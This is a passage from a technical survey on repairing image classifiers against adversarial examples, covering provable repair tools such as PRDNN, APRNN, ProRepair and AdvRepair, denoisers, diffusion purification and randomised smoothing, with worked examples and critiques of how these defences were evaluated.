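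A language model may not be necessary for such repairs. After seeing the agent's solutions, Li, Cai and colleagues wrote an ordinary script that repaired 30 of 48 faulty networks, compared with the agent's 33. The agent had a clear advantage only on five unfamiliar types of fault, where it repaired all 15 networks and the script repaired four. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, replaces the agent with a fixed procedure that measures the network, chooses among several calculations, and keeps a change only if it passes a check. In 18 tests with hidden faults, this procedure chose the right repair 15 times, and a language model with the same tools did so six times. That model was much smaller than Claude Opus, so the comparison doesn't show what the best agents can add.

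None of these studies of weight-space programming reports a test against an attacker who searches for adversarial examples.

### What an edit above frozen layers can fit

NNrepair's last-layer repairs and most of the edits by Ropinski and Kranz's agents leave the earlier layers frozen. Yao gives an exact limit for such edits. Let Φ be a table with one row of features for each image, as the frozen layers compute them, and let Y* contain the scores that the repaired layer should produce. With W and b as the layer's weights and biases, the smallest possible squared error is

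min over ΔW, Δb of ‖Φ(W + ΔW)ᵀ + 1(b + Δb)ᵀ − Y*‖² = ‖(I − Π)Y*‖²

The 1 is a column of ones that adds the biases to every row. Π is the projection onto the set of scores that a weighted sum of the features plus a constant can produce. The part of Y* outside this set remains as error, however the new weights are chosen.

Suppose the frozen layers produce the same features for an adversarial image of a cat and an ordinary image of a dog. The "cat" score should be 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, but the last layer must give both images the same score. A score of 0.5 minimizes the total squared error, which is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. To separate the two images, a repair has to change an earlier layer. Real images rarely have exactly the same features, but a weaker form of the problem arises when the features of many images overlap. The limit applies to the squared error of the scores and not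 directly to accuracy, since a label can be correct even when the score misses its target.

For a short list of images, the limit on the error is usually zero. A last layer with 128 inputs has 129 adjustable numbers per class, including the bias, so it can produce any desired scores for up to 129 images as long as their features, together with the constant, are linearly independent. A repair can correct a few dozen recorded adversarial examples perfectly without making the network more robust. After the repair, an attacker can change the pixels again to produce features that weren't in the table, and Yao's formula puts no upper limit on the error for those.

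## Repairs that come with a proof

A proof can cover every change within a perturbation budget, which no list of recorded adversarial examples can do. Several repair tools supply such proofs. The guarantees hold for the inputs the user listed, or for a region around each of them. Determining whether the repair also helps with other images requires tests or further proofs.

### Certifying a region with bounds

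Most of these proofs use bound propagation. The method starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the correct class scores higher than every other class even in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the label.

For example, suppose a neuron A has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and an image has pixels x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.9. With a budget of 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.8 and 1.0. The smallest possible sum is 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the largest is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the neuron is on throughout the region and its output has the same range. With a budget of 0.2, and pixel values capped at 1, the sum lies between −0.1 and 1.0, and ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 1.0.

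Suppose that a second neuron, B, computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5) and that the correct class leads the other class by A − B + 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, B lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The two ranges prove only that the lead is at least 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1, which is too weak to certify the classification. But A is smallest when x₁ is low and B is largest when x₁ is high, so the two extremes can't occur together. Verification programs such as DeepPoly and auto-LiRPA therefore keep the bounds as formulas in terms of the pixel values. Here the x₁ terms cancel, leaving a lead of 1.3 − x₂, which never falls below 0.3.

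The formulas become approximate when a neuron may be on or off. If its sum z can range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

k·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any k between 0 and 1.

With a budget of 0.2, these bounds prove a lead of at least 0.2, although the true minimum is still 0.3. With a budget of 0.4, the true minimum is the same, but no choice of k proves a positive lead. If the program splits the region at x₁ = 0.4 and treats each half separately, it can prove a lead of 0.11 in one half and 0.3 in the other.

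A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Exact methods avoid this uncertainty but take far longer. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that exact methods can handle networks with at most hundreds of neurons, while methods based on bounds can handle around 100,000.

### PRDNN: separating the switches from the values

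The first of these repair tools, PRDNN by Sotoudeh and Thakur, proves its results without bound propagation. Changing one weight in a classifier also changes which neurons are on, so PRDNN converts the classifier into a decoupled network with two copies of the weights. The first copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on for a given image. The second copy computes the values, and the repair edits one layer of it. Because the edit can't switch any neuron, the output is a linear function of the edited weights. Finding the smallest suitable edit is then a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

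Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the problem with a small network. For a positive input x, it computes ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x), which gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let v be the weight on x in the first neuron and w the weight on x in the second. Only the second neuron is on at 0.5, and both are on at 1.5, so the conditions are

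−1 ≤ −0.5w ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ (1.5v − 1) − 1.5w ≤ 0

The smallest change to these two weights raises w from 1 to 1.6 and v from 1 to about 2.13. In an ordinary network, this repair would fail because the first neuron would compute 2.13 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.07 at x = 0.5 and switch on, making the output there −0.73 instead of −0.8. In the decoupled network, the neuron stays off because the first copy still computes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

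The drawback is that the function can jump. When x passes 1, the first neuron's output goes straight to 1.13 instead of rising from zero. A tiny change to an image near such a border can therefore change the scores abruptly.

The example is a point repair, which guarantees the outputs for a finite list of inputs. A polytope repair guarantees them for every point in a region with flat sides, such as the line of increasingly foggy digits described earlier. PRDNN first cuts the region into pieces within which the same neurons are active. The repaired network is linear on each piece, so if the conditions hold at all the corners of a piece, they hold everywhere inside it. A line that crosses four borders has five pieces, and both ends of each piece must be checked, ten in all, because the repaired network's output may jump at each border.

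The number of corners limits this method to regions with few dimensions. A region in which 16 pixels can vary independently has 65,536 corners before any cutting, and one in which all 784 pixels of a digit can vary has about 10²³⁶. PRDNN therefore can't prove anything about a full L-infinity budget around an image.

### APRNN, and the measurement of drawdown

A decoupled network needs special software to run. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, which repairs an ordinary network without changing its structure. It can edit the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, it adds constraints that keep each neuron either on or off at the listed points.

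The example network in the APRNN paper has one input and three hidden neurons. It outputs 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for the input −0.5, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only the first hidden neuron is active for these inputs. APRNN keeps it active and the other two inactive, changes its input weight from −1 to −0.4, and changes the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1. The new bias applies to every input, so the output for 4, which wasn't one of the inputs to repair, rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

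Drawdown measures such side effects. With N as the original network, N′ as the repaired one and S as a set of inputs outside the repair, Tao and colleagues define

drawdown = accuracy(N, S) − accuracy(N′, S)

They define generalisation as the gain in accuracy on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but weren't among them. Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on clean test images, so a fall from 97% to 95% is a drawdown of 2 points. Because this is a net figure, a repair that corrects 100 of 10,000 images but causes 300 new errors also has a drawdown of 2 points, although the model now misclassifies 3% of the images that it used to get right. Users who have approved the old model should count the new errors separately.

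APRNN handles regions by their corners too, so the number of dimensions limits it in much the same way. Its extra conditions can also rule out every solution. On one small MNIST network, it corrected none of the recorded examples in several tests with 200 or more images.

### New attacks on networks with proven point repairs

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, tested these tools by using PGD to make adversarial examples from a list of images, repairing the network on those examples, and then running AutoAttack against the repaired network. The tools they compared include REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for the linear region around each listed input.

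The table shows the results for a convolutional MNIST network with 200 listed images and a budget of 0.1:

| Method | Recorded examples corrected | Drawdown (points) | Listed images correct under AutoAttack | Test images correct under AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 2.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 179 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,801 s |
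| TRADES | 91.5% | 0.4 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 18 s |

The three provable repairs corrected every recorded example, as their proofs guaranteed. The new attack then fooled the repaired networks on at least 199 of the same 200 images. The proofs were valid, but each covered only a single point or a small linear region, and AutoAttack found another adversarial point within the budget. TRADES corrected fewer recorded examples and had no proof, but it kept most of its gain under the new attack.

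At a budget of 0.05, PRDNN seems to have made this network easier to fool. With 50, 200 and 500 listed images, it corrected 69.6%, 79.8% and 89.0% of a further set of adversarial examples made from those images, but accuracy on the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack fell from 37.5% to 10.4% and then to 4.3%. The original network probably scored about 70%, since it still scored that after repair by APRNN and by the search tool CARE, which corrected none of the recorded examples. As PRDNN repaired more examples, the network improved on recorded examples but got worse under a new attack. The harmful repair of the linear classifier described earlier had the same effect.

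On CIFAR-10, the drawdown was much larger. Chi and colleagues repaired a VGG19 network with 93.4% clean accuracy and a ResNet-18 with 88.3%. With 1,000 listed images and a budget of 8/255, APRNN corrected all the recorded examples but lowered VGG19's accuracy by 82.1 points, to near chance. The drawdown for ResNet-18 was 19.5 points. PRDNN didn't finish with 500 or more images. After repair by either tool, both networks scored 0% under AutoAttack on test images.

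### ProRepair: moving the features instead of the decision

Ma and colleagues attribute much of this drawdown to changes in the last layers, which determine which combinations of features belong to which class. A large edit to these layers moves the class boundaries for all images. Their tool, ProRepair, leaves the last layers unchanged and retrains the earlier ones until the listed inputs produce features that the last layers already classify correctly. The set of all such features is the preimage of the correct answer.

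Calculating the whole preimage is infeasible, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

1. It places a box of radius 0.1 around the input's current features.
2. It uses bound propagation to check whether the last layers give the correct label everywhere in the box.
3. If they may not, it moves the centre to the point of the box where the bounds promise the greatest improvement, and checks again.
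4. Once it has found a suitable box, it trains the earlier layers to move the input's features towards the centre.

Suppose there are two features, currently 0.2 and 0.5, and the correct class's lead is the first feature minus the second. The first box extends 0.1 either side of each feature, so the lead can be as low as 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The centre then moves to (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3) and finally (0.5, 0.2), where the lead is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The input is certain to get the correct label once both its features are within 0.1 of that last centre.

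To repair a region, ProRepair uses bounds to estimate the worst point in it. If the network fails there, ProRepair repairs that point and checks the whole region again. If the proof fails, it splits the region in half along one pixel, chosen for its range and its influence on the score, and continues with the halves. ProRepair returns an ordinary network, and only once it has proved that network correct on every part of the region.

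#### The size of the regions

In most of the tests against adversarial attack, the region allows changes only to the first few non-zero pixels of an image. For MNIST, Ma and colleagues used a network with three layers of 100 neurons and let up to 16 pixels change, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They repaired one region at a time and repeated each test with 20 images. With 16 pixels, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average, failed twice, and lowered accuracy by up to 20.13 points. ProRepair took less than a second and kept accuracy stable.

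On a small CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, ProRepair repaired 48 of 50 regions when 100 values could change and 41 of 50 when 160 could. Accuracy after the repair was about 76.3% in every test. When the bounds were plain intervals instead of formulas, ProRepair repaired only 11 of 50 regions with 100 values and none with 160.

These regions are still far smaller than those an attacker's usual budget allows. On CIFAR-10, 160 values are about 5% of an image, and the usual budget is four times as large. In one test by Ma and colleagues, all 784 pixels of a digit could change, and ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 regions. But each pixel could change by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so each region contained no other image that an ordinary image file could store.

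#### Results on images outside the repair

The evidence that ProRepair's corrections carry over to new images comes from other kinds of fault. In one test, Ma and colleagues repaired an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons on 100 corrupted digits, then measured accuracy on 9,000 others with the same corruption. The averages over 15 types of corruption were:

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
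|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 s |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 99.8 s |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5.1 s |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 1,921 s |

ProRepair had a drawdown of 0.69 points and gained almost 13 points on unseen corrupted digits. The gain was far larger for fog, from 23.20% to 81.93%. REASSURE's patches changed almost nothing outside the listed inputs, so it had no drawdown and almost no generalisation.

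Unlike corruption, an attacker adapts to the repaired network. Ma and colleagues don't report testing the networks they repaired against adversarial examples with attacks on unseen images, so ProRepair's effect on robust accuracy is unknown. ProRepair returns ordinary networks, so anyone with a repaired copy could measure that effect with AutoAttack at the full budget.

### AdvRepair: a patch for each region

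Chi and colleagues propose a tool, first called AdvRepair and later PatchPro, that covers full L-infinity regions on MNIST. It keeps the original network unchanged and builds a patch for each listed image, usually a single linear layer. On MNIST, the patch takes the pixels as input and has 7,840 weights, so 1,000 listed images require about 7.8 million extra weights. An indicator compares each input with the stored images. If the input lies within the budget of one of them, the indicator switches on that image's patch, which adds its outputs to the original scores.

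AdvRepair trains each patch with bounds as the loss:

1. DeepPoly computes the highest possible value of each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, over the whole region.
2. Gradient descent changes the patch to reduce those values that are above zero.
3. When none is above zero, the proof for the region is complete.
4. If ten training passes don't achieve this, AdvRepair splits the parts of the region with the largest loss and trains again, for up to 25 rounds.

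On three MNIST networks, AdvRepair proved that the repaired network gives the correct label throughout every region around the listed images. The tests used 50 to 1,000 images and budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The repair took 13 to 19 seconds for 50 images and 12 to 21 minutes for 1,000. Drawdown was zero in every test, and AutoAttack found no adversarial example in any listed region.

These guarantees are much broader than those of PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair, but the indicator makes them easy to obtain. A program could give the same guarantee without any training by storing each listed image with its label and returning that label for every input within the budget of that image. This works as long as the regions around images with different labels don't overlap. An attacker can usually avoid these regions by starting from an image that isn't on the list. Two handwritten digits nearly always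 differ by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel, so a new digit will rarely fall into a stored region.

For CIFAR-10, the bounds would be too loose after so many layers, so AdvRepair works on the features near the end of the network. It runs PGD and FGSM within the budget, records the features of the resulting images, and draws a box around them. The patch must give the correct label inside this box. Other permitted images may produce features outside it, so Chi and colleagues state that the repair has no provable guarantee. Repairing 1,000 images took about 90 minutes. AutoAttack again found no adversarial examples for the listed images, but without a guarantee, that result is only an upper bound on robustness.

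### How AdvRepair chooses patches for new images

A new image x′ has no patch of its own. AdvRepair therefore looks at the label N(x′) that the original network gives it and switches on all patches whose listed images have the same label:

τ(x′) = { i : N(xᵢ) = N(x′) }

F(x) = N(x) + Σ Pᵢ(x), summed over i in τ(x′), for every x within the budget of x′

Here N is the original network, Pᵢ is the patch for the listed image xᵢ, and F is the repaired classifier. If N labels a photograph "cat", the photograph and all altered versions of it get every cat patch.

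Chi and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack with this rule, using test images not used in the repair. They report 91.3% to 98.3% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they report 93.4% for VGG19 and 88.3% for ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the two networks scored 64.4% and 68.2%. These results are their main evidence that the repair generalises.

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet figures exactly match the clean accuracies of the original networks, and the CIFAR-10 figures are the same for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and for 50 and 1,000 patches. AutoAttack apparently failed on every image that the network had classified correctly. The best adversarially trained network in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the estimate of human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was about 90%. A linear patch trained on 50 photographs is very unlikely to beat both.

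This is probably because the rule uses the clean image. In the test, the clean image determines the patches before the attack begins. In actual use, the classifier receives only the altered image and can't recover the clean one from it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each cat patch only adds 1,000 to the "cat" score, and the patches for other classes do the same for theirs. Every listed region then has a proof. An unseen photograph of a cat gets the cat patches, and if these stay on during the attack, no small change can produce another label, so the test shows perfect robustness. But if the classifier has to choose patches from the image it receives, an attacker can alter the photograph until the original network answers "dog". The dog patches then switch on and add 1,000 to the "dog" score. The repaired classifier gives the same answers as the original network, so it is no more robust.

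The trained patches may be less crude than this, but the training pushes them in that direction. For the CIFAR-10 repairs, Chi and colleagues removed the point at which the loss stops falling, so training keeps increasing the correct class's lead. Another of their experiments fits the same explanation. When they used a single patch for all classes, the choice of patch no longer carried any information about the clean image, and accuracy under AutoAttack on unseen CIFAR-10 images fell to between 1.4% and 7.9%. They conclude that several patches work better than one. But the single patch also corrected only 8% to 18% of the recorded examples, so it may have been too simple for the task, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

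Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may select unsuitable patches when the original network misclassifies an input. For adversarial examples, they suggest a separate detector that recognises the altered image and recovers its correct label. The whole system's robustness would then depend on the detector, which an attacker could also try to fool. They do not report testing the system with such a detector.

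The comparison with TRADES also makes AdvRepair look better than it should. In these tests, TRADES scored only 2.3% to 6.7% on unseen CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, whereas the original TRADES model scores 53.08% in RobustBench. TRADES apparently trained on the listed images alone, because its training time rose with their number, from about one minute for 50 images to 13 minutes for 1,000. The comparison is relevant to someone who has only a few images, but it doesn't show that AdvRepair outperforms adversarial training on the full dataset.

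### What would confirm a gain on unseen images

First, the repaired classifier's output must depend only on the image it receives. For AdvRepair, the patches must therefore be chosen again for every altered image, including every intermediate image that the attack tries.

A test that takes little computation could then expose the problem. The evaluator makes adversarial examples from unseen test images against the original network and submits them to the repaired one. The original network mislabels each of these images, so they will switch on patches for the wrong class. If the repaired classifier still labels most of them correctly, the patches contribute something beyond the original network's label. Otherwise, the test has already shown that the repair fails, and the evaluator doesn't need a stronger attack.

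A repair that passes still needs to be tested with a new attack that also targets the choice of patches. The attacker can look for changes that switch on a different set of patches, or for points just outside a stored region, where the indicator turns a patch off. These switches are sudden, so the gradient doesn't reflect them, and gradient-based attacks may miss the images beyond them. The evaluator should include Square Attack and start some searches from images that already fool the original network.

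Proofs for unseen images would be the strongest evidence. The evaluator could measure the network's certified accuracy by trying to certify the full budget around each of 1,000 test images that played no part in the repair. For a small network repaired by APRNN or ProRepair, the evaluator can try this with DeepPoly or auto-LiRPA. Their bounds may be too loose for larger networks, but randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image, can give certificates that hold with high probability.

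AdvRepair makes such proofs harder because its patches depend on the original network's label. If that label is the same throughout the region around an image, one set of patches applies, but the original network was already robust there. Otherwise, patches for a wrong class apply in part of the region, and the proof would have to show that the repaired classifier is still correct there. AdvRepair doesn't train its patches for this case.

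## Defences added around a trained network

Some repairs leave the network's weights unchanged and instead clean the image before it reaches the network, alter a few activations inside it, or alter the scores it returns. Owners like these defences because they don't interfere with a working network and can be removed later. But they are easy to test badly. If an evaluator attacks the network alone and then switches the defence on, the test uses only adversarial examples made without the defence in place, however strong the attack was. In a proper test, the evaluator attacks the network and the defence together, as one classifier.

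### Denoisers

A denoiser D takes an image x and returns a cleaner version, D(x). The repaired classifier runs the trained classifier f on this version, so it computes f(D(x)). The simplest denoisers blur the image or compress it as a JPEG file. Many recent ones are neural networks trained on pairs of altered and unaltered images.

A denoiser can seem to work when it is tested only on adversarial examples recorded before it was added, as a classifier of two-pixel images shows. Suppose the classifier computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, a positive score is correct, and each pixel can change by up to 0.15. The image (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.4. The worst permitted change lowers the first pixel and raises the second, giving (0.25, 0.45) and a score of −0.2. Now the owner adds a blur that replaces both pixels with their average. The recorded adversarial example has the same average as the original image,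 0.35, so both score 0.2 and the attack seems to have no effect. An attacker who knows about the blur lowers both pixels instead. The image (0.25, 0.15) has an average of 0.2 and scores −0.1. The smallest change that brings the score to zero is 0.1 per pixel with or without the blur, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

The same doubt applies to a recent denoiser with very high scores. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, found that attacks alter an image's fine detail more than its coarse shapes. Their network separates the two, processes them at three scales and combines the results into a cleaned image. They then retrain the classifier on cleaned images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 92.11% on clean images to 1.31% under a multi-step variant of FGSM. With the full defence, its accuracy was 83.95% under that attack and 83.29% under PGD.

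Pramanick and colleagues don't state whether the attacks computed their gradients through the denoiser. Their test budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.05, or about 13/255. The best adversarially trained model in RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy at the smaller budget of 8/255, so their 83% would be extraordinary if the attacks had included the denoiser. The attacks probably targeted the classifier alone. All four also depend on gradients, so gradient masking could have weakened them all.

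The 83.29% includes the effect of the retraining, so it doesn't measure what the denoiser adds to an existing classifier. The paper also lists four results without retraining, from 68.75% to 74.81% on CIFAR-10. Each is exactly 10.00 points above the paper's figure for adversarial training under the same attack. Pramanick and colleagues don't explain this pattern, and the results should be reproduced before anyone relies on them.

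### Diffusion purification

The diffusion models that supply extra images for adversarial training can also clean attacked images, without any training on adversarial examples. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the image it receives:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1 (not the perturbation budget), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t* increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the unchanged classifier labels the result. The main CIFAR-10 tests used t* = 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90 and gives the added noise a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times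 as large as the attacker's change and largely hides it.

Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike. More noise therefore removes more of the attack, but also more of what the picture shows. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.03% to 89.02% when t*, which sets the amount of noise, rose from 0.075 to 0.1.

With the longer time and a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. Nie and colleagues also claimed an advantage against unfamiliar attacks. In their tests, a ResNet-50 with L-infinity adversarial training kept 49.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack but only 4.8% when the attacker slightly warped the image. DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0% under the same two attacks.

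All these figures depend on how well the attack could compute gradients through the purifier. Software normally computes gradients by storing the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. This method needs little memory, but it is accurate only if numerical errors stay small in both the purification and the backward calculation. The purifier's output also varies from run to run, so they averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

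### Why the reported robustness fell

Later papers, including *DiffAttack* (2023), *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024), attacked the same defence more effectively. The most careful attack is in Du, Hill and Cai's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). They save the image after each purification step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This takes about twice as long as ordinary gradient computation but keeps memory use constant, and the gradients match the exact ones to within about a millionth.

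| New evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 71.29% | 51.13% |
| *DiffAttack* | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | 71.29% | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, APGD | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, PGD | 70.64% | 41.76% |

The 71.29% figure is for a larger classifier behind the same purifier. Du and colleagues tested 510 images, so the margin of error is about four points, far less than the 28-point drop.

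Attacks that use cruder gradients miss even more of the weakness. One common shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under this attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the attack's failure to how much diffusion changes even clean images. BPDA works reasonably well against blurring and JPEG compression because they leave an image nearly unchanged.

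Attacks using exact gradients were most effective against a purifier built on an energy-based model, which assigns low values to realistic images. The purifier moves each input towards such images in 1,500 small random steps. The original defence had a reported robust accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA, an attack that approximates the gradients. Du and colleagues trained a version with a smoother activation function so that its gradients would change more smoothly. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact-gradient attack.

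A careless evaluation can also underestimate a randomised defence. Suppose the purifier's noise causes a given image to be misclassified in 5% of runs. An attack that checks for success after each of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one mistake, but a fresh run on the final image would still give the correct label 95% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore saved the final images and classified them again with new noise. For *DiffAttack*, this gave an accuracy of 55.49% with one run per image and 61.57% with 50 runs combined, well above the 46.88% in the table. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly benefits from occasional mistakes, so the threat model should state how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

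DiffPure held up better under an L2 budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one purification per image and 77.65% with 50, so the large correction applies to the L-infinity results. The figures for bent images may not hold, because they came from the same kind of approximate gradient.

The remaining gain is still substantial. An ordinary classifier scores about zero at 8/255, and the same classifier behind DiffPure scores about 42%. The 42% is an upper bound, and it is well below the score of the best adversarially trained network and below what adversarial fine-tuning can plausibly reach. But DiffPure doesn't require the owner to change the classifier.

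The owner does need a diffusion model trained on suitable images. Du and colleagues tested another diffusion purifier with different training data. Its robust accuracy was 35.48% with CIFAR-10, 37.89% with CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, and only 7.65% with photographs of food. An owner who can't retrain the classifier because the original images are gone may therefore also lack the data for a good purifier. Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't correct changes in colour.

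Evaluators have begun to account for these problems. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. It tests its own purifier with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients and 20 random runs per gradient.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the image, but it classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote instead of classifying one cleaned image. The vote makes it possible to prove that changes to the image below a certain size cannot alter the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

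Take any classifier f and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often for the noisy copies. Suppose f chooses class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the probabilities can change only gradually. The proof calculates how fast they can change in the worst case:

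1. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the classifier for which A loses votes fastest. Its border is flat and perpendicular to δ, and A lies on the side that the image is leaving.
2. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. To give A the probability p_A, the border must lie at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
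3. The attack brings the image closer to the border by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. By the same argument, the probability of any other class is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A wins as long as the first value exceeds the second, which holds for every change with an L2 norm below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, A still has a probability of at least 0.75. At 0.64, the worst-case probabilities of A and B are both 0.5, so the guarantee no longer holds.

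This L2 radius of 0.64 covers every L-infinity change only up to about 3/255. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount e, the L2 norm of the change is e · √3,072, or 55.4 · e, which reaches 0.64 when e is 0.0116. Covering the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74.

#### Certifying a classifier that someone has already trained

The proof makes no assumption about f, but an ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images. It rarely chooses the correct class by a clear majority, so the certified radius is zero or tiny. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead left the classifier unchanged and passed each noisy image through a denoiser first. The proof still applies, with f as the denoiser and classifier together, because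 an attacker can choose the image but not the noise that the defender adds afterwards.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They chose the timestep whose noise level matched the noise they had added, and the model then estimated the clean image in a single step. Running all the steps, as DiffPure does, takes longer and can add details that change the image's class.

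The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for unchanged classifiers, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Salman, Sun and colleagues | Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 63.0% |
| 0.75 | 28% | 45.3% |
| 1.0 | 19% | 32.1% |

The diffusion version had a clean accuracy of 88.1% for the first three radii and 77.0% for the last. A better denoiser raised certified accuracy by 13 to 22 points with the same proof method.

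These results are the strongest evidence that a defence added after training can make a classifier more robust. At a radius of 0.5, at least 63% of the test images keep their correct label under every permitted change. A better attack might lower DiffPure's figure of 42% again, but no attack can lower a certified figure within its radius. The guarantee also covers images the owner has never seen, because the program computes a radius for each image it receives. If it certifies a received image with a radius of 0.64, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the clean original if an attacker altered one by less than that.

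The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. It is also statistical, because the program estimates p_A from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower limit, usually with a 0.1% chance of error per image. This lower limit restricts the radius even when every copy of an image gets the same label. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.90 with 100,000. The usual number for CIFAR-10 is 100,000, and each copy must pass through both the denoiser and the classifier.

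That makes the method very slow. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen measured 59.75 seconds per image for the diffusion version with a small vision transformer on ImageNet, compared with about 0.00003 seconds for the transformer alone. CIFAR-10 images are smaller and need less computation, but a service that must respond immediately could hardly certify every image. An owner can use far fewer copies for everyday classification and certify only selected images.

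Adversarial training still gives better measured results. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, one adversarially trained network had 95.74% clean accuracy and 81.44% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The 81.44% is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the 63.0% is a lower bound, so the true difference may be smaller than 18 points. The guarantee is weak against L-infinity attacks. Even an L2 radius of 1.0 covers L-infinity changes of only about 4.6/255, and only 32.1% of the images have a guarantee at that radius.

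### Short programs inside the network

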